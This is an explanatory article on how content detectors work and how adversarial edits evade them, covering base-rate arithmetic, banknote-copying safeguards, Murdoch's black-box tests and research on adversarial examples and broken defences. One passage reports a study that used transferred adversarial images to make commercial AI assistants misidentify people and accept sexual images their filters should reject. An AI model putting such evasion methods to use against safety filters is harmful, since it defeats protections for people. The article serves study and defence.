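# Detecting prohibited content when people alter it to escape detection

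## What a detector decides and how an edited copy can mislead it

Automated content detection uses software or built-in hardware to decide whether an item, such as an image, a file, a message or an order, belongs to a prohibited kind. Email providers use it to find spam, antivirus companies to find malicious programs, and online platforms to find pictures that it is a crime to share. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy a banknote, yet a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to see can make a strong image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) name the wrong object. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that such inputs exist for many model designs and in many fields of use.

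The photocopier is by far the simpler machine. It has an advantage largely because it looks for a feature that the banknote's maker put there for machines to find, and because the person copying the note can't change the note much and still want the copy.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a program that decides whether an item is prohibited. It usually computes a score, a number that should be higher for prohibited items than for permitted ones, and flags every item whose score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a permitted item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a prohibited item that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items it flags, and the detection rate is the share of prohibited items it flags.

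The operator chooses the threshold, and a choice that reduces one error rate typically increases the other, according to *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), the European Commission's report on how messaging and webmail companies look for child sexual abuse material. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) reports tests of a classifier that reads only file paths, meaning a file's name and folder location. On harmless Windows paths, its false positive rate fell from 3% to 0.5% when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85. On Linux paths, the same change lowered the rate from 24% to 2%, which was still four to eight times higher than on Windows paths at the same thresholds. A false positive rate measured at one threshold on one sort of material may therefore not hold at another threshold or on other material.

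Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random prohibited item above a random permitted one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An operator can't tell from the AUC alone how many false alarms a detector will raise for the prohibited files it catches. For example, two hypothetical detectors could each have an AUC of 0.99. The first scores 99% of prohibited files above every permitted file and the other 1% below them all, so a well-placed threshold catches 99% of prohibited files with no false alarms. The second scores 1% of permitted files above every prohibited file and the rest below them all. Catching even one prohibited file with the second detector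 means flagging at least 1% of permitted files, or 100,000 out of 10 million.

### Markers, catalogues and categories

Detectors also differ in what they look for. Marker detection looks for a sign that the item's maker put there to make it detectable. For example, the gate at a shop door sounds when a coat passes through with a security tag, but not when the tag is missing. Catalogue matching checks whether an item is the same as, or close to, one on a list of known prohibited items, much as a phone app names a song by comparing a few seconds of sound with a library of recordings. Category recognition judges whether an item never seen before belongs to a prohibited kind, as a spam filter does with each new message.

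A marker detector cannot detect an item if the maker never added the marker or somebody has removed it. A catalogue covers only what someone has already found and listed, so a new item passes however blatant it is. Only category recognition can catch a new item, but it tends to make more errors, both flagging permitted items and missing prohibited ones, because the program has to draw a boundary around a whole category and some permitted items will always lie close to it.

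### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose a company screens 10 million files, of which 100 are prohibited. The base rate, meaning the share of all screened items that really are prohibited, is one in 100,000. A detector that catches 99% of the prohibited files and flags 0.1% of the permitted ones sounds excellent, and it does produce 99 true alarms. It also produces about 10,000 false ones, since 0.1% of nearly 10 million is nearly 10,000. With a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

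bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For the example, with the detection rate fixed at 99%, the formula gives these results:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

For half of a detector's alarms to be right, its false positive rate must be about as low as the base rate. People tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) argued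 that the false alarm rate is what limits systems that detect break-ins on computers. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised a false alarm on about one harmless event in a hundred, and a rare few on one in a thousand.

False alarms create work because a person normally has to look at each one. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of automated screening of passenger records in the EU, questions whether the existing system could cope with false positive rates above 10%, since officers inspect flagged passengers by hand. It also argues that even extremely accurate mass surveillance will certainly produce many false positives.

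When prohibited content is rare, whether a detector's false alarms outnumber its correct detections depends on its false positive rate, which varies enormously between tools. Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion content items worldwide in 2024 and identified over 26,000 of them as child sexual abuse material, about one in 370,000. The true proportion may be higher, since the count leaves out whatever the tools missed. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would have raised some 960,000 false alarms on that volume. The Commission also cites a rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools, which would be expected to produce less than one false alarm in the year. A rate that low is hard to confirm in the field because a tester would need many billions of permitted items to see a single error.

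The same spread underlies much of the dispute over EU plans to scan private messages. TechRadar, in *It's just smoke and mirrors*, covered an open letter of September 2025 in which more than 500 scientists and researchers called both error rates of the best detectors unacceptably high for scanning hundreds of millions of users. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in *EU academic letter response*, answered an earlier letter from academics in 2023. It said critics had also predicted a flood of errors from PhotoDNA, a tool that matches pictures against known abuse images, but the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

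The Centre's reply is a good one for catalogue matching but a weak one for category recognition. In Google's 2024 figures, which cover matching, human reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 flagged items, or 0.54%. Moderators at Yubo, a social app, took no action on 13% of flagged cases in figures that cover new material and the grooming of children. The comparison is rough because the companies used different methods and had different base rates. Both percentages are shares of flagged cases, not false positive rates, and neither measures how much the detectors missed.

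### Accidents, disguises and adaptive attackers

Copies of an item often change by accident as people pass them on, such as when a website compresses a photograph or a scanner tilts a page. A designer can collect such distortions, test the detector on a sample of them, and expect similar results on the rest.

An adversarial edit is a change that someone chooses so that the detector errs while the item keeps its value to that person. Random testing is a poor way to find such edits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look flawless. Someone who searches for a failure may still find one, and can then use it every time. Testers therefore need to know the largest error that any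 allowed edit can cause, but they can rarely compute it. They estimate it by attacking the detector as hard as they can, so finding no errors may show only that the attack was weak.

An easier test runs the detector against a fixed list of disguises, so it measures performance against people who use those disguises. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the detector and fits the edits to it. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without such an attacker "of very limited utility". Vassilev and colleagues describe supporting evidence from Tramèr and others, who tailored an attack to each of 13 existing defences and got past all of them.

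Many real evaders use simpler methods, however. The same taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple image edits and showing no sign of mathematical optimisation. Testing the detector on a fixed list of common disguises would have been a fair test of how it handles such pages. The sample would not include pages that fooled the detector completely, because it holds only those the detector was unsure about.

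### Who can test the detector

How well an attacker can tailor edits to a detector depends on their access to it. Someone with a copy can privately test any number of edits and examine the program to learn which changes lower the score. Researchers call this white-box access.

Someone who can only submit items and see the answers has black-box access and must work by trial and error. Each attempt takes time and may alert the operator, who can limit the number of submissions or close the account. These obstacles offer only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some techniques need only the detector's verdict, without its score.

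An attacker who cannot test edits against the detector has to guess which ones will work, and a wrong guess can mean a lost account or a police inquiry. The attacker may still practise on a substitute model. Edits that mislead one model sometimes mislead another that does the same task, apparently because the two have learned similar boundaries.

Keeping a detector's design secret is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to rely on a secret only if they can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A server password meets those conditions, but a detection method installed on a million devices probably does not, because anyone with one device can study it for as long as they like, and if they work it out, the maker has to update every device.

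A detector is therefore in a stronger position at a chokepoint, a step that every user must pass and that someone other than the user controls, such as the mail server that receives all of a company's messages. The operator can limit how often people test the detector, keep records, and change the detector overnight. When the detector is inside a product, the product's owner can test it privately, refuse updates, or buy a different product. Detection on people's own phones, which the scientists' letter to the EU objected to, among other things, is in this weaker position.

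### What the edited item must keep

Access shows an attacker which edits would get past the detector, but the edited item must also remain worth having. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sort the limits into four:

- **Available changes.** In some settings an attacker can add material to an item but cannot take any away.
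- **Function.** The edited item must still do its job. They define this by testing: the two versions count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a chosen set.
- **Plausibility.** The item must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Routine processing.** The edit must survive steps such as image compression or the removal of program code that never runs, which an operator can apply before the detector computes a score.

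A function-preserving edit changes an item but leaves it able to do its job. Such edits are much easier to find for some items than for others. A detector converts an item z into a list of numbers, its features x = φ(z), and scores them. An attacker with full access to the detector may be able to work out which x would pass. For a picture, the attacker can usually find small pixel changes that produce the desired change in x, and the result is still a picture. For a program, there is generally no way to work back from x to z, and a careless change stops the program from running, so the attacker has to search for a working program whose features are close to the target. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives this gap between features and real programs as the reason evasion is much more difficult for malware than in other fields.

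Carlini and colleagues observe that altered malware need not resemble the original as long as it behaves the same way, whereas researchers normally require an altered picture to stay close to the original. Finding a change to a program that evades detection is difficult but possible. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it.

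The cut edge of a door key must be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre or the key will not turn, while the part that the fingers hold can take almost any form. A detector that measures the cut edge therefore leaves an evader very little room to alter the key, and one that compares whole outlines leaves a lot. With pictures, how much an evader can change depends on what someone wants the picture for. A pirated film keeps most of its value in a poor copy, but a counterfeit banknote has to pass as money, and nobody will accept one that looks very different from a real note.

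## Banknotes in photocopiers and image software

Two systems stop ordinary office equipment from copying banknotes. Colour photocopiers detect a pattern of small circles on the note. Many image editors, scanners and inkjet printers contain a newer program, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which detects a different sign. Both are marker detectors, since the central banks that issue the notes put the signs on them.

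Before copiers could recognise banknotes, central banks tried to spoil the copies with fine line patterns that a low-resolution copier turns into obvious stripes, an effect known as aliasing. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) classed these patterns as active features because they interact with the copying process, whereas passive features, such as the polyester thread inside the paper, are simply hard to reproduce. The report also warned that the newest copiers could already reproduce lettering so small that it looks like a thin line to the naked eye. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) reports that aliasing patterns don't work against modern high-resolution copiers, and that the next step was to make the copier itself recognise a banknote.

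### The circles that photocopiers detect

Omron, a Japanese electronics company, described a detector of this kind in *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (1995), a patent application that the European Patent Office published that July. Omron proposed printing a specified pattern on any document that people may not copy, and building a device that checks each scanned page for it. The company wanted very few false positives, a pattern that would be hard to tamper with, and a detector that could handle newly issued documents. Using a pattern makes it easy to handle new documents, because a copier from 1996 will recognise a note that a central bank designs in 2030 if it carries the pattern. A copier with a built-in catalogue of notes would need an update for every new design.

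The application's abstract does not mention circles, so the link between Omron and the pattern on banknotes rests on other evidence. In 2005 the Reserve Bank of India used the name "Omron anti-photocopying feature" in a press release about a new 50-rupee note.

The public learned about the circles from Markus Kuhn, another Cambridge computer scientist. In early 2002 he experimented with a Xerox colour copier that would not copy banknotes, and traced the cause to a pattern on the ten-euro note. His one-page presentation, *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), describes the pattern as five circles, each 1 mm across and usually yellow, though often green or orange. He chose the name because the circles resemble the constellation Orion and EUR is the code for the euro.

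Kuhn also explained how a machine could find the pattern. The circles show up best in the blue channel, the part of a colour image that records blue light. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so a yellow circle that a person hardly notices on pale paper is dark in that channel. A program can slide a template of a circle across the channel, note every good match, and then check whether any five matches have the right spacing. The check is quick, and five circles of that size and arrangement are unlikely to occur by chance.

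Designers often work the circles into the picture. They appear as the heads of musical notes on an older £20 note, as zeros in the small yellow "20"s on the US $20 note, and as flowers on some Japanese notes.

Clayton (2004), in a message to a cryptography mailing list, reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make the tested copier signal that it had found currency. Other issuers have taken advantage of this by putting the circles on cheques and ownership certificates. In December 2025, for example, people who were due compensation after a security breach at Harvard Pilgrim, a US health insurer, received cheques with several sets of circles on them. A copier that refuses such a cheque has produced a false positive if the aim is to stop counterfeit money, but the refusal is correct if the aim is to protect any document whose issuer doesn't want copies, as in Omron's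 application. In both cases the copier detects the circles and not the appearance of money, which weakens the claim that 3D printers could refuse guns as copiers refuse money.

Much about the circles is still secret. In *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft from about 2003, US officials planned to tell anyone who asked what stops a colour copier from copying dollars that they do not comment on "the confidential features of Federal Reserve notes". Clayton mentioned a suggestion that the combination of circle groups identifies the issuing bank, but said there were no firm results. Some countries, including China and India, use a different arrangement of five circles, which no official source has explained either. Copier makers do not seem to have published any error rates.

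### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

Counterfeiters can use a scanner, an image editor and an inkjet printer instead of a photocopier. By the start of 2004, central banks saw this as a growing problem. The Bank of Canada's *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004), an internal memo about a journalist's questions, mentions a shift from offset printing, which uses a press, to inkjet printers, and growth in counterfeiting over the previous five or six years.

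The central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised a system against this kind of counterfeiting in May 2000, according to *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed the system and announced it in March 2004, when the group consisted of 27 central banks and note printers. Currency News, a trade publication, later put the number of central banks at 35.

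The group's supplier is Digimarc, an American company that specialises in digital watermarks, which are faint patterns of changes that a program can detect but a person normally can't see. Digimarc's contract with BIS, the *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*, describes the system as an improvement to a copyright protection system that Digimarc already had. The company filed a censored copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November 1999 (Digimarc, 1999), so some of the work began before the governors' decision. The censored copy omits most of the technical content but still gives examples of watermarks, such as slight local changes to a printed document.

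The contract also required Digimarc to report improvements every quarter, run verification tests on request, help manufacturers add the system to their products, and deposit the source code (the human-readable form of the program) with a third party. Such a deposit typically lets a customer keep a system running if the supplier fails. The current agreement runs to the end of 2029, according to Digimarc (2022).

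Software makers receive the detector as a closed module, which takes an image from the program and returns a verdict. In slides for a talk in May 2004, Murdoch lists Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the products with the detector, and notes that even the developers of the software that uses it don't know the algorithm. A spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve said in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) that the code was free to the industry, but confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many companies had taken it. In Fox News' *Secret tracking codes found in laser printers*, another Federal Reserve spokesman said that the system was aimed mostly at personal computers and inkjet printers, not high-end office machines.

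When the detector finds a banknote, the program stops and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing currency. Many people have lawful reasons to use a picture of money, such as designers illustrating news stories. BIS said central banks would make official images available to them in countries where the technology restricts copying.

### Murdoch's tests of the software

Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, studied the closed module by automatically generating altered pictures of banknotes, submitting each one to the software, and recording whether the software identified it as currency. He had only black-box access, but the detector ran on his own computer, so nobody could limit his attempts.

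Murdoch's images showed that the software does not detect banknotes by the circles that copiers use, although people initially assumed that it did. A piece of a £10 note that contained every known set of circles opened normally, so the circles were not sufficient for detection. The software did detect a slightly larger piece of the same note, even after he had blanked out the circles, so they were not necessary either. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also refused a picture of part of a $20 note that contained no circles.

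Murdoch then tested whether the software relied on a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each colour. The software did not detect a tiled version of the $20 picture that had the same histogram as the original, so the detector must use something about the arrangement of the colours. The two programs also made the same mistakes on the same borderline images, which suggested that they contained the same code. Murdoch found Digimarc's stock exchange symbol in that code.

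Murdoch tested a 3,524 by 1,906 pixel scan of an English £20 note to find out which parts trigger the detector. From each point in a grid, he searched for the smallest square that the software still recognised. Two of the squares were only about 320 pixels wide, each covering roughly 1.5% of the scan, while other parts of the note needed much larger squares. The result is consistent with a watermark that covers much of the note and is stronger in some places than in others. It also means that copying a note in pieces and assembling them later won't escape detection unless every piece is very small or falls in a weak region.

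Murdoch couldn't produce a false positive, and he concluded that the designers would rather miss some banknotes than block permitted images. His result is encouraging but doesn't establish a false positive rate, partly because he didn't publish how many ordinary images he tried. If a tester submits n permitted images and the detector flags none, the tester can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean results would therefore show only that the rate is probably below about one in 3,300.

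Even a false positive rate of one in 3,300 would have been far too high for the companies that sell the software. If 20 million computers had the detector and each handled 500 pictures a year, the software would wrongly block about 3 million of those 10 billion pictures. At a rate of one in a million, it would block 10,000. Adobe said that the central banks had proposed other versions before the one it included in Photoshop, and that those had failed because their false positive rate was unacceptable.

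Adobe loses almost nothing when the detector misses a counterfeiter, but it gets complaints when the detector blocks a paying customer's holiday photograph. According to the Bank of Canada's memo, manufacturers took part voluntarily and were very concerned about the effect on performance and user experience. The central banks needed these companies more than the companies needed the detector, so the banks had to accept a threshold that let some banknotes through.

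### How the detector may reach its verdict

Murdoch also noticed that ordinary pictures opened quickly and unaltered banknotes produced the error message after a short time, but the software took a few extra seconds to open or refuse the borderline images he had made from altered notes.

He inferred that the detector runs a series of tests, each of which gives a score for how much the picture looks like a banknote. If the first k tests give the scores s₁ to sₖ, the running total is

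Sₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The detector compares this total with an upper limit U and a lower limit L. It refuses the picture if Sₖ reaches U and opens it if Sₖ falls to L. Otherwise it runs the next test, which is presumably slower and more accurate. In an invented example, the limits are 10 and −10. The detector opens a photograph of a beach after the first test, where it scores −12, and refuses a clean scan of a banknote that scores 12. An altered scan scores 4, then 3, then −2, so the detector keeps running tests until the total reaches a limit or no tests remain.

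A design like this would suit a product that handles mostly harmless pictures, because nearly all of them would need only the quickest test. It would also help explain how BIS could promise that consumers would notice no difference in performance. The inference is plausible, but the timing is indirect evidence, since the delays would also fit a program that searches longer for a faint watermark, for example by trying more sizes and angles, without adding up any scores. Murdoch presented his explanation as a possibility. Two years later, after also examining some of the detector's intermediate results, he still described its workings as not publicly known.

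### Misses after moderate distortion

Murdoch's last set of tests measured missed detections. He took a piece of the £20 note that the software recognised and applied a standard collection of image distortions, one type at a time. For each type he looked for the smallest amount that stopped the software from recognising the piece, and found that moderate amounts were enough. In 2006 he wrote that some minor manipulations also prevented recognition.

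These results show that the detector was far from robust, although they may exaggerate how easily a counterfeiter could exploit the weakness. Murdoch distorted only a piece of a note. A whole note contains more of the watermark, which may therefore survive more distortion. He also didn't print the altered images to test whether anyone would accept them as money. On the other hand, his distortions came from a fixed list, so the tests are a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

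The tests are also more than twenty years old. Digimarc's contract provides for improved versions, and the software in today's products may behave differently. Assessing the current system fairly would require new tests on whole notes as well as pieces, and a judgement of whether each altered image would still make a passable note.

### What the counterfeiting figures show

National authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes, one of the lowest ratios since the launch of the euro. The €20 and €50 notes accounted for about 80% of the counterfeits.

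Nobody appears to have published an estimate, for the euro or the dollar, that separates the detectors' effect on counterfeiting from that of other protections. The US officials who drafted the questions and answers of about 2003 gave no counterfeiting figures. They claimed that the system "raises the cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting with a computer and would be fully effective once manufacturers had deployed it widely.

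The effect of the circles is hard to estimate because several measures arrived at about the same time. Colour copiers, for example, also had a tracing system that let police identify the machine that had made a counterfeit. A letter from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997), which prints US notes, encloses draft plans by the Japanese copier makers' association for licensing the software that reads the traces. The association claimed that this software had already proved effective in preventing counterfeiting on colour copiers, but it gave no figures and was asking each country for a fee of 500,000 yen. If its claim was right, some of the credit people give to the circles belongs to the tracing system, which deters counterfeiters by making them fear arrest and doesn't block any copies.

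The United States added the circles to its notes at different times, which accidentally created something like an experiment. The $20 and $50 notes got them in the 2004 series, the $5 note in the 2006 series, and the $100 note in the 2009 series, while the $1 note has never had them. A researcher with records of how each seized counterfeit was made could check whether copier counterfeits of a note fell after it got the circles, relative to notes without them. But the redesigned notes also had new features for the public to check, so a fall might have come from shopkeepers spotting more fakes. Counterfeiters might also have switched to notes without the circles, which would increase counterfeits of the comparison notes and exaggerate the circles' effect.

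The quality of the counterfeits is also hard to interpret. The ECB says that most are easy to detect because they have no security features or only very poor imitations. Perhaps the detectors have kept good copies out of circulation. Or counterfeiters may have found that crude copies are good enough, since a busy cashier barely looks at a €20 note. Somebody had accepted many of the counterfeits in the ECB's count as real before a bank or a shop noticed. A fairly rough copy can evidently pass as real, which gives an evader more room to distort the image.

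### Why banknotes are easy to protect this way

The greatest advantage is that the central bank designs the mark. It can choose one that machines find easily, test it before printing any notes, and add a new one when it redesigns the currency. The euro is due for a redesign, and ECB (2026) reported in September that almost ten million people had taken part in its survey on new banknotes. A redesign is slow to take effect because old notes stay in use for years and older machines will not recognise a new kind of mark. Central banks still put the circles on new notes, including the Japanese series of 2024, so they apparently think the mark is useful even though it has been publicly known since 2002.

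There are also few designs to detect. The euro has seven denominations, and a few dozen currencies have only some hundreds of designs in total. Digimarc and the central banks can test the detector on every design, which is impossible when the prohibited items are photographs or messages that people have yet to create.

The watermark is also part of the artwork that the public recognises, so someone who edits the image heavily enough to hide the watermark risks producing a note that looks wrong.

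Few companies make the machines, so they can agree on a standard without a law, and most buyers will never come across a machine outside the agreement. The Japanese association's draft budget assumed 5 million yen in total from copier makers at 500,000 yen each, which implies about ten companies. The US officials said that all the major inkjet printer manufacturers in the world were working with the central banks. The agreement is weaker for software, because a new image editor is much cheaper to develop than a new printer, and nothing obliges its author to include the module. The system also doesn't stop a counterfeiter who owns a printing press, which has no scanner or software driver to contain a detector.

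A copy that gets past the detector still has to get past people and other machines. Genuine US notes are printed on cotton and linen paper, and intaglio printing, which presses the paper very hard into inked grooves, leaves raised lines that a photocopier can't reproduce. The National Research Council thought these defences would weaken as office equipment improved, and that untrained cashiers couldn't easily check most of them. Banks and shops now also rely on machines. The ECB and the national central banks of the euro area test cash-handling machines to see whether they identify counterfeits, so if a fake €50 note fools a shopkeeper, the bank may still catch it when the shop deposits its takings.

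## Images altered to fool classifiers

A classifier has to learn from examples what dogs look like, because photographs of dogs don't carry a mark designed for machines to find, as banknotes do. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture's pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for each possible label. The arithmetic depends on weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network correctly labels a large collection of example pictures. Nobody chooses the features that the trained network relies on, and some of them are very easy to disturb.

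### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a wrong label of their choice. If x is the picture, f(x) the label that the network gives it, and l the wrong label, they wanted the change r that

minimises ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and x + r must still be a valid picture. An exact answer is too hard to compute, so they settled for an approximation, which turned out to be enough. For every picture they tried, in every network they tried, they found an altered version that the network mislabelled and that a person could hardly tell from the original. They called these pictures adversarial examples. In one demonstration they took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time,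 had labelled correctly, and made it label every one of them "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes did far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still identified about half of them correctly. Changes chosen to fool the classifier, about one-sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling around a picture will rarely hit.

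### How many small effects add up

One early guess was that deep networks are so irregular that odd pockets are bound to occur. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite, that a very simple model has the same weakness. Take a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

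Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the evader may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is two or three brightness steps. The evader darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing all 10,000 pixels lowers it by 1. In general, the score falls by εmn, where ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

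If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel. The sum of n coin tosses, each counted as +1 or −1, typically lands about √n from zero, so in a picture with 10,000 pixels the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The deliberately chosen change alters each pixel by the same amount but moves the score a hundred times as far. This ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the picture and reaches a thousand at a million pixels.

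If the detector flags every score above 0 and a prohibited picture scores 0.5, the chosen change lowers the score to −0.5 and the picture passes. For the picture to pass after a random change, the score would have to move fifty times as far as such changes typically move it, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. Testing with random changes would almost certainly not reveal the weakness, but anybody with a copy of the detector could exploit it on the first attempt.

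Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers build them that way to make training easier. They predicted that a single quick calculation could therefore find a damaging change, by working out which direction of change in each pixel hurts the network's accuracy and moving every pixel a small step that way. On digits altered with this method, one network made errors 89.4% of the time and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. Copies of the network trained on digits with random noise did about as badly on altered digits, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on digits altered by the same method lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

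The linear explanation is incomplete, however. A typical network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many of these pieces between a picture and its altered version, more than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that the network is close to linear in that neighbourhood. The arithmetic above still holds for a linear detector, and small effects can evidently add up in a network too.

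### Why an edit made for one model can fool another

Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool each of six models, then tested them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. For two networks of similar design but different sizes, the rates were 7% in one direction and 20% in the other, whereas larger random noise caused no errors in either. Altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate examples. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it is why practicing on a substitute model can help someone fool a different one.

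*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network mislabel most natural images and also works well on other networks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes made for many different networks reveals shapes a person can recognise, such as a frog. This suggests that the changes add a weak trace of another object, which every network has learned to detect, though the experiments do not rule out other causes.

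Pictures altered to fool public models can now fool commercial systems too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) prepared altered pictures on public models and submitted them to commercial assistants that accept images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without access to their inner workings. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify people or accept sexual images that a filter should reject, the success rate was between 22% and 100%, depending on the model and the task. They used only techniques that have been public for about a decade, and they count the rates as lower bounds because a real evader could test several versions and use the best. Edits that only make an assistant see the wrong thing transfer much better than pictures that try to make it disobey its instructions, which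 transfer unreliably.

Classifiers are harder to fool with a physical object than with an altered file. The file reaches the classifier unchanged, but the object is seen through a camera, in light and at an angle that its maker can't fix in advance, so a change that depends on exact pixel values may not work. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated attacks in principle on self-driving cars, face recognition and the matching of images against lists. They add that simpler means, such as a plainly visible sticker, often have the same effect in practice. This fits the linear example, because an evader who doesn't mind being noticed can change a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little.

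### Ten detectors of altered images

After 2013 many researchers tried to make networks label altered pictures correctly, with little success. Others tried to build checks that detect and reject altered pictures, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten such checks from seven papers and tested them on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They tried each check against an attacker unaware of it and then, where that was informative, against one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors claimed even against the unaware attacker, since the inventors had mostly tested weak attacks. Against the informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as the digits.

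| What the check examined | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The picture itself, using a second network (digits) | Caught 98% or more | Evaded every time, with changes about 10% larger |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network (photographs) | Caught 81%, but flagged 28% of unaltered pictures | Evaded, with changes 34% larger and still invisible |
| Whether the inner values are typical of the label (digits) | Caught them | Evaded, with changes 86% larger and starting to show |
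| Whether the answer stays the same when parts of the network are switched off at random (photographs) | Caught 95% | Evaded, with changes about five times larger and still invisible |
| Whether blurring the picture restores the right answer (digits) | Corrected 80% | Evaded, with changes no larger |

One of the failed checks had passed its inventors' test only because of a quirk in the digit images they used. They had found that altered digits differ from genuine ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the picture, where the pixels of genuine digits are almost always exactly 0 and the attacks had raised them slightly. The check failed on colour photographs, which have no empty border. Another check did even worse on photographs. It was meant to flag pictures that look untypical, but 80% of the altered photographs looked more typical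 than the originals.

Keeping a trained detector secret did little to stop attacks. Carlini and Wagner had the attacker build a substitute detector using half the training images, then tested the resulting edits on a detector trained on the other half. Against one of the detectors that used a second network, 98% of the edits still worked, and the changes were only 4% larger than those used against an unprotected network. Randomly switching off parts of the network held up best, and Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for further work.

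### Defences that hid the way down

To find a change that fools a classifier, an attacker usually computes the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel, and follows it step by step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences worked by spoiling the gradient. For example, a defence may pass the image through a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere even though its value changes from one step to the next. The attacker can get around this by using the gradient of a smooth approximation. If a defence relies on randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

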